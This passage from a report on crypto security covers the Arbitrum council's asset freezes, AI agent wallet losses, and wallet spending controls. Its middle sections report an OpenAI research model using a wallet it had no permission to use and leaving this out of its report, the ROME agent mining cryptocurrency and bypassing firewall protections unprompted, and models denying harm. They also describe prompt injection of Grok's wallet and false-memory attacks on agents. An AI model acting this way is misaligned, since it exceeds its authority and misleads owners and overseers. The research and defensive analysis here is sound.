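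A thief could also exploit this power. If nine council members approved a disguised request, as Bybit's signers did, they could hand over far more than the $71 million they rescued, and emergency actions have no waiting period. In April, Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction and the council members verified it before signing, so it matters to everyone with money on the network how independently the members verified it.

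Participants in the discussion under the Foundation's notice mostly supported the freeze, but several asked the council to publish rules on what justifies a seizure, who may request one and whether the authorities have to be involved. One wrote that the community could judge whether the council was fast enough by whether it had taken hours or days. It took days, and Travers Smith quotes a council member who described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political".

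A second case suggests that this is the council's normal pace. In May the Arbitrum Foundation told the council about a flaw in one of its governance contracts. The repair took about 66 hours from that first message, according to the Foundation's notice of 24 May, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). No funds were at risk, so the members had less reason to hurry. Even so, a body that needs two or three days can't stop a theft in progress, though it can recover money if the thieves wait to move it.

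Published rules would make the council faster as well as safer, because its members could settle some of the ethical and political questions before the next theft. Under one such rule, the council would first freeze assets for a short period, such as 72 hours, and the freeze would lapse unless the council published its evidence. This would also help people whom investigators had wrongly linked to a theft. Travers Smith warns that a council might take an innocent person's assets after a tracing mistake, and that the person might then have a claim against the council.

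Some users would prefer that nobody had the power to freeze funds. L2BEAT's Stage 2 comes close to that by letting the council act only on errors that the chain can prove. A theft carried out with valid transactions isn't such an error, so a Stage 2 council couldn't have frozen the KelpDAO money. Users would be safer from the council but would lose whatever it might have rescued. For someone who keeps ordinary savings on a rollup, a small chance that nine signers misuse their power may be a worse risk than a theft from some other protocol. A lending protocol that regularly accepts other projects' tokens as collateral has more reason to want the council.

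### Who gets the frozen money?

Freezing the KelpDAO ether took less than three days. Returning it proved much harder.

On 25 April, Aave Labs and others proposed releasing the frozen ether to a joint recovery fund, and Arbitrum's voters supported the proposal in a preliminary vote. On 1 May, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO. According to The Defiant, they argued that the ether was North Korean property, which creditors could claim, because investigators had publicly attributed the theft to a North Korean group. That attribution had also helped to justify the freeze, since the council had acted with information from law enforcement about who the thieves were.

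Aave's American company went to court to have the notice removed. It argued that a thief doesn't own what he steals and that the ether belonged to Aave's users, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*. Aave also asked that the creditors post a bond of at least $300 million if the restraint stayed in place. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that the DAO backed the release while the notice still blocked it.

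On 8 May the court allowed a compromise. *[Constitutional] AIP* (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues, 2026), the amended proposal that followed, explains that the DAO could vote to send the ether to Aave's company. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so the company could not spend or distribute any of it without the court's permission. Nobody would breach the notice by voting. The order did not settle the main question of whether the victims or the creditors should get the money.

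Meanwhile, other DeFi projects raised more than 137,700 ether, worth nearly $327 million, through their fund, DeFi United. This was far more than the council had rescued, although some of it was in loans. Customers were more likely to get their money back from the fund than from the frozen ether.

The council used the same power again at the end of October, after thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. It froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, together worth about $31 million, or about 0.5% of the theft, at the prices Basis Desk gave a few days later. By 1 December, Binance had recovered or frozen roughly $2.86 billion in total, nearly all of it through other bodies, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026).

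The release followed the rules this time, but slowly. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports 160.6 million ARB in favour by 2 December, above the 150 million needed. Voting was due to end on 4 December, and a delay of at least 18 days would follow. The proposal is also subject to any court orders and depends on Binance agreeing to cover legal claims against the council's members. A court in Abu Dhabi had already issued an injunction in November as part of a $6.5 billion asset freeze, which Varghese describes in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*.

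Nobody could sell the ether while it was frozen, and its price fell from $2,254 on 2 November to $1,704 on 1 December, reducing the value of what the council had saved by about $4.6 million. Stablecoins would have kept their value, but a DAO that freezes other assets should decide early whether someone may convert them while the owners argue.

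## What has happened when AI agents held the wallet?

In the thefts from Drift and KelpDAO, people and ordinary software moved the money. In the few documented cases where an AI agent moved it, the sums were much smaller. One agent made a mistake, outsiders took control of others, and two research models sought cryptocurrency without being told to.

### Lobstar Wilde: a balance missing from memory

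On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told it to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes. The agent could trade and send tokens on its own. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in its honour and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet.

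The agent began tipping people who begged from it on X. Each time, it bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to them. A few days after the launch, a man asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, about 52 million tokens with a market value of about $441,000.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the error to a crash that forced him to restart the agent in a new session. The agent reread its old messages and resumed tipping, but it no longer had a record of the tokens strangers had given it. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, and mistook all 52 million tokens it held for the new purchase.

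Estimates of the loss depend on the price used, and ForkLog puts it at only about $250,000. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes but got only roughly $40,000, probably because the token had too few buyers. He returned nothing, but the publicity generated enough trading fees that the agent's wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

Pash describes no spending cap, second signer or delay. His only real protection was the small balance, and it failed because anyone can send tokens to a blockchain wallet. Strangers had raised the amount at risk almost tenfold. So an owner who relies on a small balance also has to stop the agent from spending tokens that arrive unexpectedly.

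A cap of $500 per payment would have stopped the transfer if it covered LOBSTAR, but a cap that counted only SOL would have recorded the payment as zero. Pash could also have limited each payment to 1% of the wallet's holding of that token. This limit needs no price feed and would have cut the loss to about $4,400. An allowlist would have been no use because the agent regularly tipped strangers.

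### AIXBT: orders from the owner's dashboard

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker got into the agent's control dashboard at 2:00 UTC and queued two instructions to send the money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, as saying the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation". The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

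The maintainer has a point. The attacker's instructions came through the channel the owner used and needed no disguise, so a model that was better at spotting planted instructions might well have obeyed them too.

Checks outside the dashboard would still have worked. A cap of 5 ether a day would have kept about $97,000 in the wallet through the first day. An allowlist that the dashboard couldn't edit would have blocked both payments, and so would requiring a second signature from someone who approved payments outside the dashboard. A delay would have helped only if somebody had checked the queued payments before it ended.

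### Grok and Bankr: a wallet that nobody managed

Bankr is a service that trades and sends tokens in response to written requests, including posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and one of these accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder says that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's account controlled the money.

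On 4 May 2026 an attacker got Grok to publish a reply that Bankr's software treated as a payment order. Bankr sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. BeInCrypto reports that they were worth about $174,000 at the time, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

The attacker quickly sold the tokens but later returned about 80% of the money. A group from the DRB community says he offered to return it only after the group obtained his personal details. The remaining 20%, roughly $35,000, was still in dispute when BeInCrypto published its account. A thief who had stayed anonymous would have had little reason to return anything.

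An earlier version of Bankr's software protected against this kind of attack by ignoring all replies from Grok, but its developers left that rule out when they rewrote the program. The rewrite would not have removed a spending cap in a separate contract.

The attack also involved a membership token that widened the wallet's powers. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the wallet this token, whereas CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the token was already there. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, agrees with BeInCrypto and adds that the token let the agent bypass the standard transfer limits. The other two accounts don't mention these limits, and her company, Giskard, sells security tests for AI agents. CryptoSlate lists spending limits among the controls that would have changed the outcome, so the wallet may never have had an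 effective cap.

If Rivera Campos is right, a stranger could remove the wallet's limits by sending it a membership token. The attackers at Drift, by contrast, first had to mislead two council members. The token shows only that somebody paid for extra features, which the wallet's owner may not have wanted. Bankr could have required the owner to accept any new power and then delayed the change by a day.

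Even then, Grok's wallet would have had no attentive owner. If Bankr had asked Grok's account to accept the new power, the attacker could have tried to trick Grok into agreeing. Delays and multisigs also depend on an attentive owner, so a low default cap suits an unmanaged wallet best. A cap of $1,000 a day would have reduced the first day's loss from $174,000 to $1,000, as long as the membership token couldn't lift it. An allowlist that started empty would have prevented the loss.

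Bankr restored the block on Grok and gave users optional controls, including a switch that stops replies on X from triggering payments. But blocking Grok protects only one wallet, and later in May Bankr had a second breach that affected 14 wallets. With a default cap of $1,000 a day on each, 14 wallets could lose at most $14,000 a day, unless the attackers could also change the cap.

Attackers can target whichever agents visit a website, not only well-known ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. These pages show that people are attempting the attack, but not that any agent has paid.

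### Models that went after cryptocurrency unprompted

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens and then used a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value.

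*AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the wallet was poorly protected and that the model considered ethical objections before going ahead. The model also left the spending out of its report on the work, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). It was pursuing the task it had been given, so it wasn't hostile in the sense of having a goal its owner would reject, but it used means that nobody had authorised.

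A cap on the model's own wallet would have made no difference, because the tokens came from a different wallet. Requiring a second signature on that wallet would have protected them. For a cap to work, the owner also has to prevent the agent from signing for any other account, for instance by making a signing service its only route to the network.

An earlier case involved an agent that no one had given a wallet. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the Alibaba team that built an agent model called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where the team was training ROME by trial and error. The team first suspected a break-in or a configuration mistake, but the alerts recurred across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training logs, it found that the agent had started the programs responsible for the traffic.

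The agent had used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computing work that a blockchain rewards with new coins. It had also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass some of the firewall's protections. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

ROME was not subject to any of the three checks, and none would have stopped the mining, because they restrict payments and ROME was using its owner's computing power to earn coins. The nearest equivalents would have been a cap on processor use per task and an allowlist of outside addresses the servers could contact.

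The logs are good evidence that the agent started the mining, but weaker evidence of why. The team calls the mining a side effect of training. That fits Marino and Juels's argument that money is useful for almost any goal, but the team's paper contains no sign that ROME had a plan for the coins.

The table shows what a cap of $1,000 a day would have done in each case, assuming it covered every token and neither the agent nor an attacker could change it.

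| Case | What the agent could do | Value moved | Largest loss per day under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | Trade and send tokens alone | About $441,000 | $1,000 |
| AIXBT | Send ether when its dashboard told it to | About $106,200 | $1,000 |
| Grok's Bankr wallet | Trigger payments by posting replies | About $174,000 | $1,000 |
| OpenAI's research model | Sign for a wallet it had no right to use | Test tokens of little value | No effect |
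| ROME | Run programs on training servers | Computing time | No effect |

### Would current models make the same mistakes?

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Nearly every test had a matching version without the suspected cause, and ordinary code checked whether the agent had done harm. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the suspected cause was absent.

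None of the five models repeated Lobstar Wilde's transfer or Grok's. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated both, which suggests that newer models are less likely to make these particular mistakes. GPT-5.6-luna passed the Lobstar Wilde test all 60 times, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The evidence for the other models is weaker because they had only a few attempts each. The test may also differ somewhat from the original incident, because Wang and colleagues seem to have built it around a token amount in the wrong unit, whereas Pash blames a gift that the agent no longer had in its memory.

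Current models caused harm more often when they had too much authority than when they were given planted instructions. In tests based on incidents where an agent took a drastic step that a person would normally have had to approve, they caused harm in 29% to 44% of runs. In tests with planted instructions, the range was 0% to 28%. Planted instructions never led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cause harm in 138 sessions, but it caused harm in 29% of the runs with too much authority. Most of the agents tested handled files or code instead of money, but the results still suggest that an owner shouldn't remove a spending cap just because a new model is harder to hijack.

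Wang and colleagues took the tests that each model failed most often and added a warning after every tool result, describing the danger and its consequence. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but remained as high as 62% for other models. A wallet could easily warn that a payment would send the agent's entire holding, worth $441,000. This might have stopped Lobstar Wilde, but an owner couldn't rely on it as much as on a cap.

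The tests also show that the OpenAI model's incomplete report was not unusual. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Owners who check payments against the blockchain's record should therefore include accounts that the agent was never supposed to use.

### Planting false memories

Lobstar Wilde went wrong because its memory was missing information, and an attacker can cause similar trouble by adding false information to an agent's memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack in ElizaOS, a popular framework for building crypto agents.

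Researchers first got an ElizaOS agent to send them a tiny amount of real ether by replying to it on X. Telling the model to treat outside text as information, not instructions, stopped that attack but not the next one, in which they planted a false record in the agent's stored history. The agent shared one memory across platforms, so a record planted on the chat service Discord could later redirect a payment that an honest user requested on X.

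Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of more than 150 crypto tasks, such as transfers, trades and DAO votes, with over 500 attacks. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions planted in outside data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but attacks using false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time even against the most advanced model in the study. In one version of the test, the agent had instructions to ask the user before any financial transaction, but it often went ahead without asking when the false memory was persuasive.

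Extra training worked much better. After Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of such attacks, successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 to 2 of 121. The tests used simple, one-step tasks, and the attacks resembled those in the training data, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Even at a 1.7% success rate, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

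All these models are now old, and newer ones may be less vulnerable to false memories. But Patlan and colleagues' disagreement with DeFi practice is still relevant. They consider allowlists and manual confirmation too restrictive for agents meant to act alone, and would rather train models to handle money responsibly. Training does reduce the number of bad payments an agent attempts, but an allowlist would have blocked a redirected payment to an unknown address, whatever false memories the model had.

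### Testing the checks instead of the agent

Wang and colleagues also tested defences. When a simulated user had to confirm each important action, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. Checks built into the agent's tools, including spending caps, allowlists and restricted credentials, failed to prevent harm in 26 of 730 sessions (about 4%). When the researchers adapted the tests to get around these checks, the rate rose to 98 of 352 (28%). Most of the adapted tests that succeeded changed the form of an action so that it no longer matched a rule. The study doesn't report separate results for spending caps, and a cap on total spending is harder to evade this way than a list of forbidden actions.

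The perfect score overstates how well confirmation works, because the simulated user never got tired and approved only what the task had asked for, unlike the people who approved the transfer of Bybit's ether. Confirmation also made the agent less useful. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) compares several guards for an agent's wallet in 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. A fixed allowlist stopped 100 of the 140 attacks. In all 40 it missed, something changed between the check and the payment, as when a contract's owner replaced its code. Simulating each payment in advance stopped only 81 attacks and missed every one of this kind. An AI reviewer that saw a clean simulation result also became more likely to approve such an attack.

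Ghosh's own guard stopped 131. It simulates the payment, checks the result against the owner's policy, and attaches conditions to the transaction, such as the minimum the wallet must receive. The wallet cancels the whole transaction if the real outcome breaks any condition, so a change after the check can't make the result worse than the policy allows.

The remaining nine attacks took money from the wallet through 20 to 30 small trades that each satisfied the policy. A budget of $5,000 per session kept the loss from each attack to $4,760 or less, from a wallet holding about $1.85 million. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to other attacks, though the budget would still limit the loss.

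### A short and lopsided record

Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and Grok's wallet together lost about $720,000 at the prices of the day, while Drift lost roughly 400 times as much in an afternoon. This doesn't show that agents are safer than people, because nobody has published a count of the payments that agents make correctly, and without one no one can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Owners may also have kept the sums small because they didn't trust the agents with more.

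Publicity also affects which losses are reported. Two of the three losses happened on X in front of thousands of people, whereas a company whose agent pays a false invoice has little reason to announce it. Wang and colleagues found 199 incidents that met their criteria, across all kinds of agents, and only ten involved payments or trading. They corrected 76 of the 253 records they first collected, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model, so details in early news reports may be wrong.

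What counts as an incident also matters. Marino and Juels cite a person who talked an AI bot called Freysa into releasing a $47,000 prize pool in November 2024, but this was a game in which players paid for the chance to persuade the bot.

The evidence is weakest for timelocks and multisigs. The published accounts of these cases don't describe any agent whose payments had to pass through either, so the cases can show only what those checks might have prevented. No documented case involves a hostile agent with a large sum of real money. The OpenAI model and ROME come closest, but in both cases the behaviour bypassed the owner's wallet, so none of the three checks applied.

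## What controls do agent wallets offer, and what is known of how well they work?

The agents that lost their owners' money in 2025 and 2026 had few effective limits on what they could send. Companies including Fireblocks, Circle, the exchange Coinbase, the wallet maker MetaMask and the custody company Cobo now sell wallets that enforce limits from outside the agent. Their manuals describe what each wallet is designed to do, but there is much less evidence on how the wallets perform under attack.

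### Five wallets and their rules

MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two settings, Guard Mode and Beast Mode. Guard Mode has lists of permitted networks, addresses and token recipients, and a limit on the total that can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. The owner must approve any transaction that falls outside the lists or exceeds the limit. Beast Mode has no lists or limit, and the owner must approve only transactions that look malicious or contracts that look risky.

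In Cobo's wallet, an agent gets permission for each task by proposing a "pact", which sets out what it will do and how, the rules for each payment and when its authority ends. The owner can change the terms before approving them. Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions* explains that the wallet then allows each payment, refuses it or refers it to the owner, and that it refuses anything the rules don't mention.

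Coinbase has two versions of its agent wallet. With the simpler one, an agent can pay only for online services that accept x402, a payment protocol, and can't send money to an address of its choice. The other, a command-line version, lets the agent send money and trade.

| Wallet | Who can sign | Where the limits apply | What happens above a limit | Who can loosen the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
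| Fireblocks | Fireblocks' vault, at the agent's request | Fireblocks' signing service | Refusal, or approval by phone if the owner has set that up | Two approvers, if the owner follows Fireblocks' advice |
| Circle | Two key shares together, neither exposed to the agent | Circle's service | Refusal | The owner, with a code sent by email |
| Coinbase, simpler version | A wallet the owner opens with an emailed code | Coinbase's wallet software | Refusal | The owner, in the wallet app |
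| MetaMask, Guard Mode | MetaMask's servers, in protected hardware | MetaMask's service | A pause until the owner approves | The owner, with a second confirmation |
| Cobo | The agent's machine and Cobo together | Cobo's service, before it signs | Refusal, or a pause for approval | Nobody during a pact; the owner must approve a new one |

Suppose the DAO's agent, which has a cap of $100,000 a day, asks to send the auditor $200,000. MetaMask would hold the payment for the owner's approval. Fireblocks and Cobo would either hold it for approval or reject it, depending on the rules. Circle would reject it, so the DAO would have to raise the caps and remember to lower them afterwards. Until it lowered them, the agent could spend the higher amount on anything the other rules allowed.

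None of the five manuals describes a timelock. Cobo's *AI Agent Wallet* (2026), a marketing guide, recommends delays for large transactions, but Cobo's manual has no rule that makes an approved payment wait. Cobo can pause a payment for the owner's approval, and if the owner doesn't respond, the request expires and the money stays where it is, whereas a payment under a timelock can go ahead once the delay ends. Expiry is safer for an owner who may be asleep or away, although it also blocks urgent payments. Only the owner sees the request, so outside experts can't spot a bad payment as they might in a public timelock queue.

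MetaMask partly follows the rule that tightening controls should be fast and loosening them slow. Switching to Guard Mode takes effect immediately. Switching to Beast Mode requires the owner's approval but no waiting period, so one mistaken approval immediately removes the lists and the limit.

The default protection on new wallets also varies widely. Circle applies a cap of 100 USDC a month until the owner sets a different one. With Cobo, the agent owns the wallet and has no restrictions until a person pairs the wallet with the phone app. Cobo describes the unpaired state as useful for testing, but it is safer to pair the wallet before putting much money in it.

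### The same limit can count different things

A daily cap of $1,000 covers different spending in each of these wallets. Circle's caps count only USDC and EURC, its euro stablecoin, although the wallet can also hold ether and other tokens. The tokens that Lobstar Wilde and Grok's wallet gave away would not have counted towards them. Circle users can guard against such losses by keeping other tokens out of the wallet or restricting which contracts the agent can call.

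Circle counts a token approval at its full amount against the spending cap when the agent submits it, which many caps don't do. But setting a new cap doesn't cancel old approvals, so anyone who already has one can still collect the money without going through Circle's checks.

MetaMask's *Outflow policy* covers all kinds of tokens by simulating each transaction and estimating the dollar value of what leaves the wallet. It counts trades as well as payments, so swapping 10 USDC for ether and then the ether for another stablecoin counts as $20 of outflow, even though the owner still has about $10. An agent that moves $1,000 back and forth between two tokens five times a day would need a limit of $10,000, and a thief could then take $10,000 if the wallet held that much. Separate limits for trades and for payments to outsiders would avoid this.

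Cobo's wallet can limit the dollars spent, the tokens spent or the number of transactions over periods from an hour to 30 days. Cobo's *Spend limits* says that when no price is available for a token, the wallet skips the dollar limit and lets the payment proceed. By contrast, it refuses payments that no rule covers. Cobo recommends token limits for assets without prices, but an owner could set them for every asset so that a cap still applies if a price feed fails.

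Cobo also tells the agent why it refused a payment, including the limit, the amount already used and when more will be available. This can help a mistaken agent correct its request, but a hijacked or hostile agent can use it to take the maximum without triggering another refusal. A safer design would give the agent only a refusal and send the details to the owner.

Coinbase's caps limit spending per call and per session. Its manual gives examples of $0.05 per call and $5 per session, which would allow 100 calls at the maximum price in each session. The total loss then depends on how many sessions the agent can open before somebody stops it.

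### What the owner approves in a pact

A pact reduces the number of requests because the owner approves a whole task at once. In one of Cobo's examples, an agent plans to buy ether with USDC every Monday at 9 am. The rules allow up to $200 per transaction on one exchange, and the pact ends after 30 days or $3,000.

The plan needs at most $1,000, because a 30-day period contains at most five Mondays. The listed rules would let the agent spend the whole $3,000 on the first day in fifteen $200 trades. To enforce the plan, the owner would have to add a limit of $200 in any seven days and lower the total to $1,000.

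The agent drafts both the plain-language plan and the rules, so an owner who reads only the plan may approve far more than the task needs. Tornado Cash's voters made a similar mistake when they relied on a description of a proposal. Software could show, next to the plan, the most the rules let the agent spend and how soon, for example "up to $3,000, possibly today". The owner could then judge the risk without studying the rules.

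### A second signature that belongs to the wallet company

MetaMask, Circle, Coinbase and Cobo all say that their customers keep control of their money, but the customers still depend on these companies to enforce the rules. This is clearest at Cobo, where either of two separate pairs of key shares can sign a payment. Cobo and the agent's machine sign the agent's payments, while Cobo and the owner's phone sign payments that the owner starts.

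Cobo calls this split "a mathematical guarantee, not a software promise". Stealing the share on the agent's machine isn't enough to make a payment. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to steal the share, because its machine will sign whatever it requests, and only Cobo's software can block the payment. The share on the owner's phone isn't used to sign the agent's payments, even those the owner has to approve in the app. The spending limits therefore depend on Cobo's software and the people who can change it.

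This arrangement can still be much safer than giving the agent a whole key. But Cobo belongs to both pairs, so an outage there could stop the owner's own transfers as well as the agent's payments. An owner who might need to add collateral to a loan overnight would be safer keeping some money elsewhere.

An agent that can read the mailbox where its owner receives approval messages could approve its own requests, and many people give agents access to their email. Circle emails a code when someone changes the rules. MetaMask emails approval requests to people who signed in through a browser, and sends them to its phone app for those who signed in with a QR code. Circle's instructions for agents, called a *Skill*, require a human to provide the code, but a hijacked agent may ignore them. The owner needs to use a mailbox the agent can't open, or approve requests on a separate phone.

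Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* includes another confirmation step, in which the agent's software can show a preview of a payment and sign only after it receives a second, confirming request. That request comes through the same tool the agent uses, so it doesn't prove that a person saw the preview. Fireblocks treats this step as an extra precaution and recommends approval through its own signing service as the stronger control.

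### The standards underneath

An ordinary Ethereum account accepts any payment with a valid signature. A smart account is a contract that can apply further tests. Ethereum's *EIP-4337*, now usually called ERC-4337, describes how to use smart accounts without changing the network's basic rules. The agent signs a request, and a service called a bundler puts it into a transaction with requests from other users. A shared contract, the entry point, calls the agent's account to check the request and, if the account accepts it, calls the account again to carry it out.

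Under ERC-4337, each smart account has its own rules for checking requests, so it has a spending limit only if someone has written one. The account can also set an expiry date for a request, which the approvals collected by Drift's attackers lacked. If the expiry field is set to zero, the request never expires.

A dollar cap is harder to fit into this first test. Under the 2024 text's standard rules, the test can't depend on information that might change before the payment, such as a live token price. The account can instead check the price while making the payment, and cancel the payment if it exceeds the cap. The account still pays the network fee on a cancelled payment, so an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden payment slowly drains the account.

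Two draft standards from 2024 cover permission to spend from someone else's account. Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7715*, describe how an app asks for permission, and McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7710*, describe how it uses that permission. MetaMask's *ERC-7715 permissions* gives the example of an app that may spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month. It would work as follows:

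1. Request. The app asks the owner's wallet for an allowance of 10 USDC a day, with an expiry date.
2. Grant. The wallet shows the request to the owner, who approves or rejects it. The wallet may change the amount if the app permits that.
3. Use. When the app wants to buy ether, it sends the purchase and its proof of permission to a contract called a delegation manager.
4. Check. The manager confirms that the permission is valid and tells the owner's account to act.

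The owner could lose up to 300 USDC over 30 days through a single approval. That risk is reasonable in exchange for 30 fewer prompts if the wallet clearly displays the total. A malicious app can request far more, and Ethereum's ERC-7715 requires wallets to warn users about dangerous permissions.

Both drafts rely on other software to enforce the limit. ERC-7715 leaves this to the wallet and says users must ultimately trust the wallet's software. Ethereum's *ERC-7710* leaves the method of checking to the delegation manager. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes extra contracts that add restrictions. If many accounts trust the same delegation manager, a flaw in it could expose all of them, as the faulty modules did at Gnosis Pay.

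### Paying a website with x402

x402 takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response that a website can send when it wants money. In Fireblocks' version, a payment takes six steps:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a set of market data.
2. The website replies with a price and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. The agent can check that nobody has altered these terms on the way.
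4. It chooses a payment method that its wallet supports.
5. Fireblocks checks the owner's rules and signs a permission to collect the money.
6. The agent repeats its request with the signed permission attached. The website has a payment service collect the money on the blockchain and then supplies the data.

The check in step 3 detects altered terms, but it doesn't assess whether the price is fair or the data is good. Coinbase says refunds depend on the seller. A cap set for payments of a few cents makes this risk tolerable, because a dishonest seller can take only a few cents at a time.

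A wallet's limit may not cover an x402 payment, because somebody else collects the money. MetaMask says its 24-hour limit doesn't yet include Permit2 signatures, a common type that x402 can use. If an agent can make x402 payments this way from a MetaMask wallet, the limit may not restrict them, leaving the owner to rely on the allowlists and a small balance.

Some x402 sellers can accept payment through an ERC-7710 permission. Fireblocks can't sign these permissions, so an agent using Fireblocks can't pay a seller that accepts no other method. An owner who adds a second wallet to pay such sellers also gives the agent a second spending allowance.

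Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, which sometimes appears alongside these standards, creates three public registers: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients and one for checks of their work. Clients give scores from 0 to 100 and can attach proof of an x402 payment. The standard contains no spending limits and describes payments as "not covered here".

An owner might use reputation scores to decide which agents to add to an allowlist. The standard warns that one person can create many fake clients to inflate an agent's score, and that registration can't guarantee the agent is honest. If a wallet automatically allowed payments to any agent with a high score, strangers could add themselves to the list by inflating their scores. The owner still needs to cap payments to agents with good scores.

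### A common record of each decision

MetaMask, Circle and Cobo each have their own way of writing rules, so an owner who changes wallets has to rewrite them and may not notice that "daily limit" now covers different tokens. Algithami proposes two shared formats that would help. The Transaction Intent Schema would specify exactly what an agent is trying to achieve, and the Policy Decision Record would document how a wallet applied its rules to the request.

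For the auditor's payment, the first could state the recipient, the token and a maximum of $200,000. The second could record that the payment exceeded the daily cap and who approved it. An investigator could then tell whether a loss came from a bad rule, a rule the wallet failed to apply or a person who approved the wrong payment.

Algithami's survey drew on 317 works and compared more than 20 systems, including how they hold keys, apply rules and recover from failures. It distinguishes agents that only read data, those that draft transactions for others to sign, those that act with delegated permission, those that sign alone and those that work in groups. Letting an agent sign alone instead of acting with delegated permission removes most of the protection that the permission provides. The survey proposes two formats and a set of tests for agents' safety, but it doesn't provide results on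 how much the formats would reduce losses.

### When should the wallet ask a person?

Companies that sell agent wallets often argue that human approval is too slow. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes Coinbase's claim that agents are "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". Cobo, in its marketing guide, calls manual signatures a bottleneck for agents that make hundreds or thousands of transactions.

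CryptoSlate's *MetaMask just gave AI agents a DeFi wallet with a leash* (2026) notes that approving a payment of less than a dollar can take longer than making it, while the same step protects the owner in a large DeFi transaction. A multisig is impractical for buying five cents' worth of data, but that doesn't show that a DAO should let its agent send $200,000 without other signers' approval.

A review pays for itself if

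amount > cost of the review / (share of payments that are bad × share of bad payments that the reviewer catches)

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $5, one payment in 1,000 is bad, and the reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones. The formula puts the break-even payment at $5 / (0.001 × 0.9), or about $5,600. If three signers each spend five minutes, it rises to about $16,700. But if one in 100 payments to new recipients is bad, a single review is worthwhile for any of those payments above about $560. These rates are invented, but the result supports the usual reply to the vendors, that only large or unusual payments need human review.

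Suppose the DAO's agent makes 1,000 payments a month, totaling $300,000: 10 large ones averaging $19,200, 90 medium ones averaging $1,000 and 900 small ones averaging $20.

| The agent asks about | Requests a month | Share of the money reviewed | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over $5,000 | 10 | 64% | 50 minutes |
| Payments over $100 | 100 | 94% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Every payment | 1,000 | 100% | 83 hours 20 minutes |

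Reviewing the 900 smallest payments would take 75 hours and cover 6% of the money. But a thief can choose the size of a payment, so the wallet also needs a cap on the total it can send without approval. With a threshold of $5,000, the DAO's ordinary unreviewed payments come to $108,000 a month, or about $3,600 a day. A daily cap of $5,000 on unreviewed payments would leave some room for busy days and limit a thief who stayed below the threshold to $5,000 a day.

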